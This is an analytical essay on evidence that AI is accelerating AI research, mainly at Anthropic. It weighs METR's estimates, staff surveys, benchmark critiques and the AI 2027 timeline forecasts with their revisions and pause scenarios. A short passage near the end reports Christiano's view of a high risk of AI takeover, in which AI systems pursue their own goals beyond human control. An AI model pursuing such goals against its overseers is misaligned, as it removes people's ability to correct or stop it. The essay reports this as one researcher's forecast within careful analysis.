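Anthropic's employees report much larger gains than the benchmarks suggest. In informal Slack polls and interviews, users of the most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, double the figure they had given for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express. Infobae reports that METR considered the answers very weak evidence because people had put little effort into them and a gain in one person's productivity is not the same as a gain in the company's speed.

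The figures of 12 and 2 can both be correct because they measure different things. The employees compared October's best model with no AI. METR compared a whole year of progress, made mostly with weaker models, to an earlier period when Anthropic's staff already had some AI help. Some of October's gain would also appear in benchmark scores only after Anthropic had trained and tested its next models.

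The parts of a project that AI doesn't speed up limit how much faster the whole project can go, as in Thorstad's argument about bottlenecks. The table shows the overall speedup if AI makes part of a project 12 times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged.

| Share of the project's time that AI speeds up | Speed of the whole project |
|---|---|
| 25% | 1.3 times |
| 50% | 1.8 times |
| 75% | 3.2 times |
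| 90% | 5.7 times |
| 100% | 12 times |

A shortage of computing power could have a similar effect even if AI sped up everything people did. In the earlier example where researchers and computing power were complements with an elasticity of 0.5, twelve times as many researchers would multiply total research effort by only about 1.8.

People also do more low-value work when it becomes quick. A researcher might make ten charts in the time one used to take, but learn little from the other nine. In a survey published in May, METR (2026) asked respondents how AI had changed the speed and value of their work. The median answer was 3 times for speed but only 1.4 to 2 times for value, depending on the question. When asked the same question about different dates, respondents estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and 2 times in March 2026, and expected 2.5 times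 in March 2027.

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* proposes a stricter way to interpret such claims. A fourfold gain would mean that Anthropic was indifferent between keeping AI and having its technical staff do four hours of work in every hour without it, including in meetings and while thinking. A gain that large from Mythos is very unlikely, according to the post. By the same standard, a twelvefold gain would mean that AI was worth as much as doing twelve hours of work in every hour, and people giving a quick answer to a Slack poll probably don't make that comparison.

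Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers each contributed eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years. It calls this figure "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain" because counting lines measures the quantity of code and ignores its quality.

Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, concludes from the eightfold increase that coding agents alone have more than doubled researchers' effective output, if each line of code is as good and as concise as before 2025. The gain in output could be well below eightfold because research also depends on other work. For example, if output is the square root of code multiplied by all other work, an eightfold rise in code alone raises output 2.8-fold. The assumption about quality is the weak point, since AI can easily write more lines than a task needs. Kwa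 notes that others at METR disagree with his conclusion.

### The companies' own figures

Anthropic's official estimate, in its August Risk Report, was lower than METR's in November. According to Benzinga (2026), the report stated that AI made the company's research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. Anthropic had become less confident in this judgement because its most concrete tests were starting to saturate.

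METR reviewed public and private versions of Anthropic's risk report. It thought the public version "overall understates" the acceleration at the time, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models as of 15 July were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. A company that waits for a clear measurement before acting might therefore not learn until months later that it had crossed such a threshold.

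METR had raised a related problem in May, when it reviewed Anthropic's February report and found that its conclusion was not adequately supported (METR, 2026). METR said that the staff survey had a small sample and poorly framed questions, and that Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it. The November assessment suggests that this possibility is real, because employees told METR that most of the speed-up came from AI assisting people, with little from AI working alone.

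In September, Anthropic began publishing its R&D Automation Index. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* describes the index's six levels, which range from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI can complete most of a task from a high-level instruction under human oversight. The share of work at AL4 rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. AI at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work, and no area had reached AL5.

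The index measures the share of work that AI leads, so it doesn't show how much faster research is going. If AI took over 26% of the work completely and did it instantly, and the rest took as long as before, research would go about 1.35 times as fast. The true effect could be larger, because AI also speeds up tasks it doesn't lead, or smaller, because people still have to oversee the tasks it leads. Anthropic acknowledges that companies have no standard method for measuring this and that using AI to evaluate AI's work is risky. The rise over six months is still striking, and the index would be more useful if other companies published comparable figures.

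McCandlish announced on 5 November that Anthropic would within weeks publish its own analysis of its pace, including where the company stood relative to the thresholds in its safety policy. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions but wrote that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the company's research.

OpenAI announced in September that, by its own measurements, it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". It uses the term for a system that can, under human direction, do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The label looks generous, since OpenAI later reported a 46% success rate on tasks of two to four hours. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI aims to have a full AI researcher by March 2028 and describes its progress as strong.

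### Naam's case against the benchmarks

Naam argues that AI looks much less impressive in records of everyday work at OpenAI and Google than it does on benchmarks. In September, OpenAI published monthly success rates for research tasks of different lengths, and it updated them in November. Google DeepMind published a similar chart covering a single period when it announced its Gemini Argon model. From these records, Naam calculates that AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and about nine minutes at Google.

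He had already raised OpenAI's own figure to allow for failures that were not the model's fault, such as ambiguous instructions, impossible tasks and broken tools.

Naam compared these times with the times he would expect from benchmark scores. Among the models METR has tested, each gain of about five points on the Epoch Capabilities Index goes with a doubling of the time horizon at 80% success. Extending this relationship to newer models gives task lengths 33 times those in OpenAI's records and 41 times those in Google's. For OpenAI, the predicted length is almost nine hours and the recorded length is 16 minutes.

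Part of the gap comes from how people measure the length of a task. METR's times come from generally skilled programmers, and an expert who knows the code might finish up to ten times faster. OpenAI's researchers are experts on their own projects, so a tenfold difference would not be surprising. Adjusting for it would leave a gap of about 3.3 times at OpenAI and 4.1 times at Google, or about two doublings at most.

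The choice of an 80% success rate matters too. At 50%, the horizon of OpenAI's agents is probably around two hours, several times longer than 16 minutes. Which rate is more relevant depends on how much time a failure wastes. An agent that succeeds half the time can save a lot of effort if a researcher can tell in a minute that its work is wrong, but even 80% may be too low if checking takes as long as doing the work.

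Short horizons are also compatible with METR's estimate for Anthropic. An assistant that reliably does 16-minute tasks could speed up a researcher who does many of them a day, even if it couldn't run a project. Naam's figures are therefore strong evidence against the claim that AI can already replace researchers, but much weaker evidence against the claim that it helps them work faster. His figures also come from different companies than METR's.

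Naam's point about growth is harder to answer. He found that OpenAI's horizon at 80% success grew far more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trends predicted. A fixed difference between experts and ordinary programmers would not affect the growth rate, and neither would a consistent error in METR's human times. If the slower growth continues, the gap between benchmarks and real work will keep widening, and forecasts based on benchmark trends will be too early by a larger margin each year.

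One possible explanation is that researchers give better models harder work. A two-hour task in October might be vaguer or less routine than one in June, so the success rate could stay flat while the models improved. Four months is also a short period for measuring a trend, and Google's chart has no trend. OpenAI could test the explanation by running its June and October models on the same sample of real tasks and having the same people judge the results.

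## Scenario forecasts that date the takeoff

Anyone who wants to date the takeoff has to extrapolate from company records. The best-known attempt is *AI 2027*, a detailed story that Daniel Kokotajlo and several colleagues published in April 2025. Kokotajlo had left OpenAI the year before and founded the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In *Introducing AI 2027*, a co-author's summary of the story on Astral Codex Ten, AI agents improve gradually through 2025 and 2026, then become good enough at coding to speed up AI research. AI passes human level in mid-2027 and reaches superintelligence by early 2028.

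A story this specific is almost certainly wrong in places. Eli Lifland, another co-author, said in *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (Filan, 2026) that the team gave perhaps a 10% or 20% chance to the particular goals its fictional AI develops. The dates have better support because the team also published numerical forecasts.

### A century of research in ten months

*Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) divides the takeoff into four milestones. A superhuman coder does coding work 30 times as fast as a company's best engineer, and the company can run 30 copies of it for every human researcher. A superhuman AI researcher does the same for all of AI research. A superintelligent AI researcher is vastly better than the best human one, and artificial superintelligence is vastly better than the best human at every cognitive task.

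The forecasters estimated how long human researchers would need to get from each milestone to the next without AI help or more computing power for training. They then estimated how much AI would speed up software progress at each stage.

| Milestone | Date in the story | Median date in the simulation | Speed-up of software progress | Human-only time to the next milestone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | March 2027 | March 2027 (assumed) | 5 times | 4 years |
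| Superhuman AI researcher | August 2027 | July 2027 | 25 times | 19 years |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | November 2027 | November 2027 | 250 times | 95 years |
| Artificial superintelligence | December 2027 | April 2028 | 2,000 times | |

The human-only times add up to 118 years. If the speed-up rises exponentially with progress across each gap, the three gaps take about 4.8, 3.6 and 1.9 months, or about ten months in total. If the speed-up stayed at 5, the same work would take almost 24 years. The one-year takeoff therefore depends mostly on the larger speed-ups, for which there is the least evidence.

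Kokotajlo and Lifland arrived at the figure of 5 by reasoning about how researchers spend their time. They supposed that writing code would go about 100 times as fast, but that people would still have to wait for experiments and decide what to try next. For the figure of 25, they relied mainly on surveys that asked AI researchers about hypothetical situations. Their 80% interval for the last gap ran from 2.4 years to a million years of human work, and their interval for the date of superintelligence ran from June 2027 to after 2100. They later added a disclaimer that the forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgement.

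Second Thoughts' *When Decades Become Days* works out what a speed-up of this size would take. AI could make research 2,500 times as fast by choosing experiments ten times better, learning five times as much from each, avoiding the bugs that waste half of them, and using a twenty-fifth of the computing power. Any one of these gains would be remarkable, and the scenario needs something like all four within months.

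### The disputed curve

The starting date of March 2027 came from a separate model in *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025). One method extrapolated METR's time horizons, starting from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon of 15 minutes at 80% success. Lifland's median estimate was that a superhuman coder would need a horizon of ten years on tasks like METR's, with an 80% interval from one month to 1,200 years.

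Critics have focused on the shape of the curve. Lifland gave a 45% chance that growth would be "superexponential", with each doubling taking 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling starts in March 2025 and takes 4.5 months, infinitely many doublings fit into 45 months, so the horizon becomes infinite in December 2028, whatever its initial length. The table gives dates on this curve and on an ordinary exponential, both starting in March 2025 and leaving out the model's other adjustments.

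| Horizon required | Every doubling takes 4.5 months | Each doubling takes 10% less time |
|---|---|---|
| One month of work | September 2028 | July 2027 |
| 10 years of work | April 2031 | April 2028 |
| 1,200 years of work | November 2033 | August 2028 |

On the superexponential curve, making the requirement 120 times harder delays the superhuman coder by only four months. The forecast therefore depends mostly on the assumed shape of the curve, and a reader who sees that it uses METR's data could easily miss this.

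Lifland and Jurkovic had two reasons for the assumption. Horizons had doubled faster in 2024 than over the longer record, though this was based on few data points, and someone who can manage a one-month project probably needs little extra skill to manage a two-month one. Some curve of this kind is plausible if AI eventually handles projects of any length. But neither reason supports a figure of 10%, and the exponential rows show how much the results depend on it.

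In May 2025, Lifland responded to feedback by moving this method's median from 2027 to 2029. He also moved the median of a second method, based on the research tests in RE-Bench, from 2028 to 2030. In December, he and his colleagues disclosed a programming error that had shifted the model's median by about nine months. For example, the code gave a speed-up from AI of 3.06 halfway to a superhuman coder, when it should have given 1.87.

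The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) replaced the group's earlier model and put full automation of coding three to five years later, largely because it projected less help from AI before that point. In the new model's second phase, AI also improves at "research taste", the ability to choose worthwhile experiments, so the model covers both the arrival of automated coding and the takeoff after it.

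### How the scenario scored

Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that quantitative measures had moved at roughly 65% of the pace the scenario predicted. They raised the figure to about 75% in July after more data came in, and gave a range of 70% to 90% in August.

The score depends on the averaging method. Averaging over categories of prediction gave 58% to 66% in February, but averaging over individual predictions gave 75%. Results also varied widely between categories. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the $18 billion in the story. In the story, the best score on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified rose from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the actual best score reached only 74.5%.

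The most important measure for takeoff, the speed-up of AI research by AI, was well behind schedule. Lifland and Kokotajlo had lowered their estimate of AI's usefulness in early 2025, so their estimate for the end of the year was close to their original one for the scenario's start. Revenue can grow on schedule without any feedback loop, so the overall score gave little evidence of whether one was operating.

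If the rest of the story unfolds at 65% of the scenario's pace, the takeoff moves from 2027 to between late 2027 and mid-2029. Allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff moves the estimate to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

### Later, then earlier

News reports often treated 2027 as the forecasters' best guess for automated coding, but it was earlier than the medians Lifland and Jurkovic published at the time. Their later forecasts use different milestones. A company has an Automated Coder if it would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. This milestone is slightly easier to reach than a superhuman coder. A company now has a SAR if it would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI.

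| Forecast made | Milestone | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder | 2028 (Jurkovic), 2030 (Lifland) |
| January 2026 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 (Kokotajlo), early 2032 (Lifland) |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 (Kokotajlo), mid-2030 (Lifland) |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 (Kokotajlo), January 2029 (Halstead), January 2030 (Lifland) |
| August 2026 | SAR | About the end of 2028 (Kokotajlo), about 2030 (Lifland) |
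| November 2026 | SAR | Likely in 2027 (all the forecasters) |

Lifland's dates moved two years later during 2025, even though the new milestone was easier, and then moved earlier by more than two years. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, attributed the April change mostly to METR's newer time horizons. Kokotajlo had also cut his estimate of the horizon an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, a judgement based on how much one model, Claude Opus 4.6, had impressed him.

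By August the group wanted an alternative to time horizons. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) conceded that nobody knows what time horizon an Automated Coder needs, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. They preferred to extrapolate how much AI speeds up coding. They assumed that the speed-up minus 1 grows exponentially, because an AI that gives no help has a speed-up of 1.

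Kokotajlo estimated a speed-up of 2 today, a required speed-up of 20, and a doubling time of five months for the speed-up minus 1. That figure has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028. If AI made coding only 1.2 times as fast in August, as METR's developer trial suggested at the high end, the figure would start at 0.2 and the date would be May 2029.

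Kokotajlo was struck that three methods, based on time horizons, coding speed and revenue, gave him nearly the same date. But he had chosen the inputs to all three. In a note to the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, the group admitted they might have unconsciously picked values that confirmed their existing views, though they had tried to choose them before looking at the results.

Earlier versions of the forecasting model applied each software improvement immediately. The revised version includes a delay, because a company has to train a new AI model before it gains anything from a better training method. This change made very fast takeoffs less likely, as one would expect from Ord's argument about the minimum length of each round.

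### The November 2026 update

METR's finding that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI, changed the forecasts within days. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published on 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect SAR to arrive in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. They give a 35% to 65% chance, depending on the forecaster, that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028.

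They calculate that the 1.7-fold speed-up from AI implied by METR's figures is five months ahead of the original scenario. This measure was now the one ahead of schedule, after lagging furthest behind in February.

The 1.7-fold speedup covers all AI progress, including the part that comes from more computing power. If software accounts for half of progress, as Jurkovic assumed for 2024, software has to advance 2.4 times as fast to produce that speedup.

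The update extends several trends to SAR.

| Method | Date of SAR |
|---|---|
| Extend recent gains in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend employees' estimates of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing speed-up from each point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
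| Tom Davidson's simple model of a software explosion | Sometime in 2027 |
| AI Futures Model, keeping only runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

These dates agree more closely than the evidence justifies. The methods share much of their data, nearly all of which comes from one company, and several rely on employees' estimates or on Anthropic's ratings of its own work. Davidson's model gives a date in 2027 only if software improvements alone can sustain an explosion. The straight-line method is the most cautious in one respect, since it includes no further acceleration, but its date still depends on an assumption about how much research taste a SAR needs.

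The February date deserves the least weight. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up of at least 1.7 by November had been under 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive one. The group got the new date by keeping only the few simulated histories that matched METR's estimate. When they also required a speed-up of only 1.2 in May, the predicted date moved later.

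A result with such a low probability under a model can mean that the world is on an unusual path, that the model is wrong, or that the measurement is wrong. Suppose there was a 4% chance that the true speed-up had reached 1.7, and that METR's methods would produce such an estimate 60% of the time if it had and 10% of the time if it hadn't. The estimate would then raise the probability that the speed-up had reached 1.7 from 4% to only 20%. Lifland and colleagues looked for faults in the model and reached no strong conclusions. They published quickly because they thought the matter was urgent, and they warned that the modelling might contain errors.

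The researcher Ryan Greenblatt was also surprised. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's blog, thezvi, he had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Mowshowitz thought people should have revised their dates months earlier, but he puts the chance of SAR in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to it existed by the end of 2028. That seems a more reasonable response to one partly redacted report about one company.

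### Other forecasts for 2027 and after

Paul Christiano, whose 2018 argument made him the leading defender of a gradual takeoff, now gives some of the earliest dates. In a November 2026 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he put the chance of superintelligence within a year at "maybe a 1/3" if developers do not slow down. Zvi (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, quotes him as saying that his clearest past error was expecting slower progress. He changed his mind because of AI's results in mathematics and computer science, and because of the METR report.

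His forecast is close to the AI Futures Project's, since superintelligence is harder to achieve than the automation of white-collar work. But both forecasts rely on METR's report, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation.

Christiano's lectures that month were mostly about the dangers of AI. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, sees a high risk of an AI takeover within three years and a meaningful risk within six to twelve months. In a takeover, AI systems pursue their own goals and people can no longer stop them. He stressed that any such number is a subjective opinion with no quantitative model behind it. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports his view that AI progress cannot continue at this pace indefinitely but shows no sign of slowing in the next four years.

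Superintelligence within a year would be hard to reconcile with a soft takeoff as usually described, but it would not strictly refute his 2018 prediction, because that prediction was about world output.

OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, at least two months later than a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) in 2027. But this is a company goal, and OpenAI has reasons to set an ambitious one. Anthropic predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* considered that unlikely and asked for intermediate predictions that people could check sooner. Patel expects AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030, according to The Long Game's *Dwarkesh Patel on the World After AI’s Next Leap*.

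Some people who take a fast takeoff seriously still give later dates. Scott Alexander, who helped write AI 2027, published his forecasts in *My AI Opinions* on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, in June 2026. He gave AI a 25% chance of being able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs by 2027, a 50% chance by 2034 and a 75% chance by 2045. He also gave an even chance that at least ten more years would pass before AI actually did half of those jobs. He was most uncertain about how research would progress with far more talent than computing power, which could make self-improvement fizzle out or go "vertical".

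METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (February 2026) uses fewer assumptions than the AI Futures Model to reach its date. Because the model doesn't treat research taste as a separate skill, its author regards it as a forecast of when automation arrives and accepts that the takeoff afterwards could be faster than it implies. This forecast and Alexander's predate METR's work at Anthropic. Naam wrote *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* after that work and still thinks the AI 2027 curves greatly overstate what AI does in real research.

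### What a pause would do to the dates

None of these technical forecasts gives the chance that companies or governments will slow AI down. Until August, the AI Futures Project had been unclear about whether its dates allowed for a slowdown, and some of its forecasters explicitly assumed there would be none. It now gives dates for development that goes as fast as technically feasible. The actual expected date must therefore be later, by an amount that depends on politics.

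The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported a call by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for a voluntary global slowdown, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump opposed it. Anthropic has also set a threshold for when AI makes two years of progress possible in one year. Rodriguez writes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that by then the company plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring its own AI development closely.

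How much a pause delays the date depends on what stops and who takes part. Suppose the leading company is 12 months from SAR, with progress running at twice the old pace, and its closest rival is four months behind.

| Slowdown | Months until the first SAR | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | |
| All companies stop all AI research and training for six months | 18 | 6 months |
| All companies stop training for six months, but other research continues at half the usual rate of progress | 15 | 3 months |
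| Only the leader stops for six months | 16 | 4 months |
| All companies return to the old pace | 24 | 12 months |

If only the leading company pauses, its rival reaches takeoff first, so a longer pause by the leader adds no further delay. Companies that stop training but keep looking for better methods can use what they found as soon as training resumes. The effect of limiting computing power is harder to assess because it depends on how well extra researchers can replace experiments, and Whitfill and Wu got two incompatible estimates of this.

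Theft could also cut a pause short. Christiano worries that if a company finished a very powerful model and then held it back, someone could steal the model or the methods for building it. The company would then face a close rival and find it hard to keep waiting. He therefore wants companies to slow down now, before they have such a model, and use the time to improve security. Lifland and colleagues would prefer an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement.

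A pause would also make the November forecast hard to grade. If companies paused for half of 2027 and there was no SAR by the end of the year, Lifland and his colleagues could fairly say that the forecast's condition was not met, and so could not settle the matter with critics who fairly replied that it would not have arrived anyway. The speed-up from AI in the months before any pause would be a better test, since the straight-line and filtered forecasts imply very different speed-ups by the spring of 2027.
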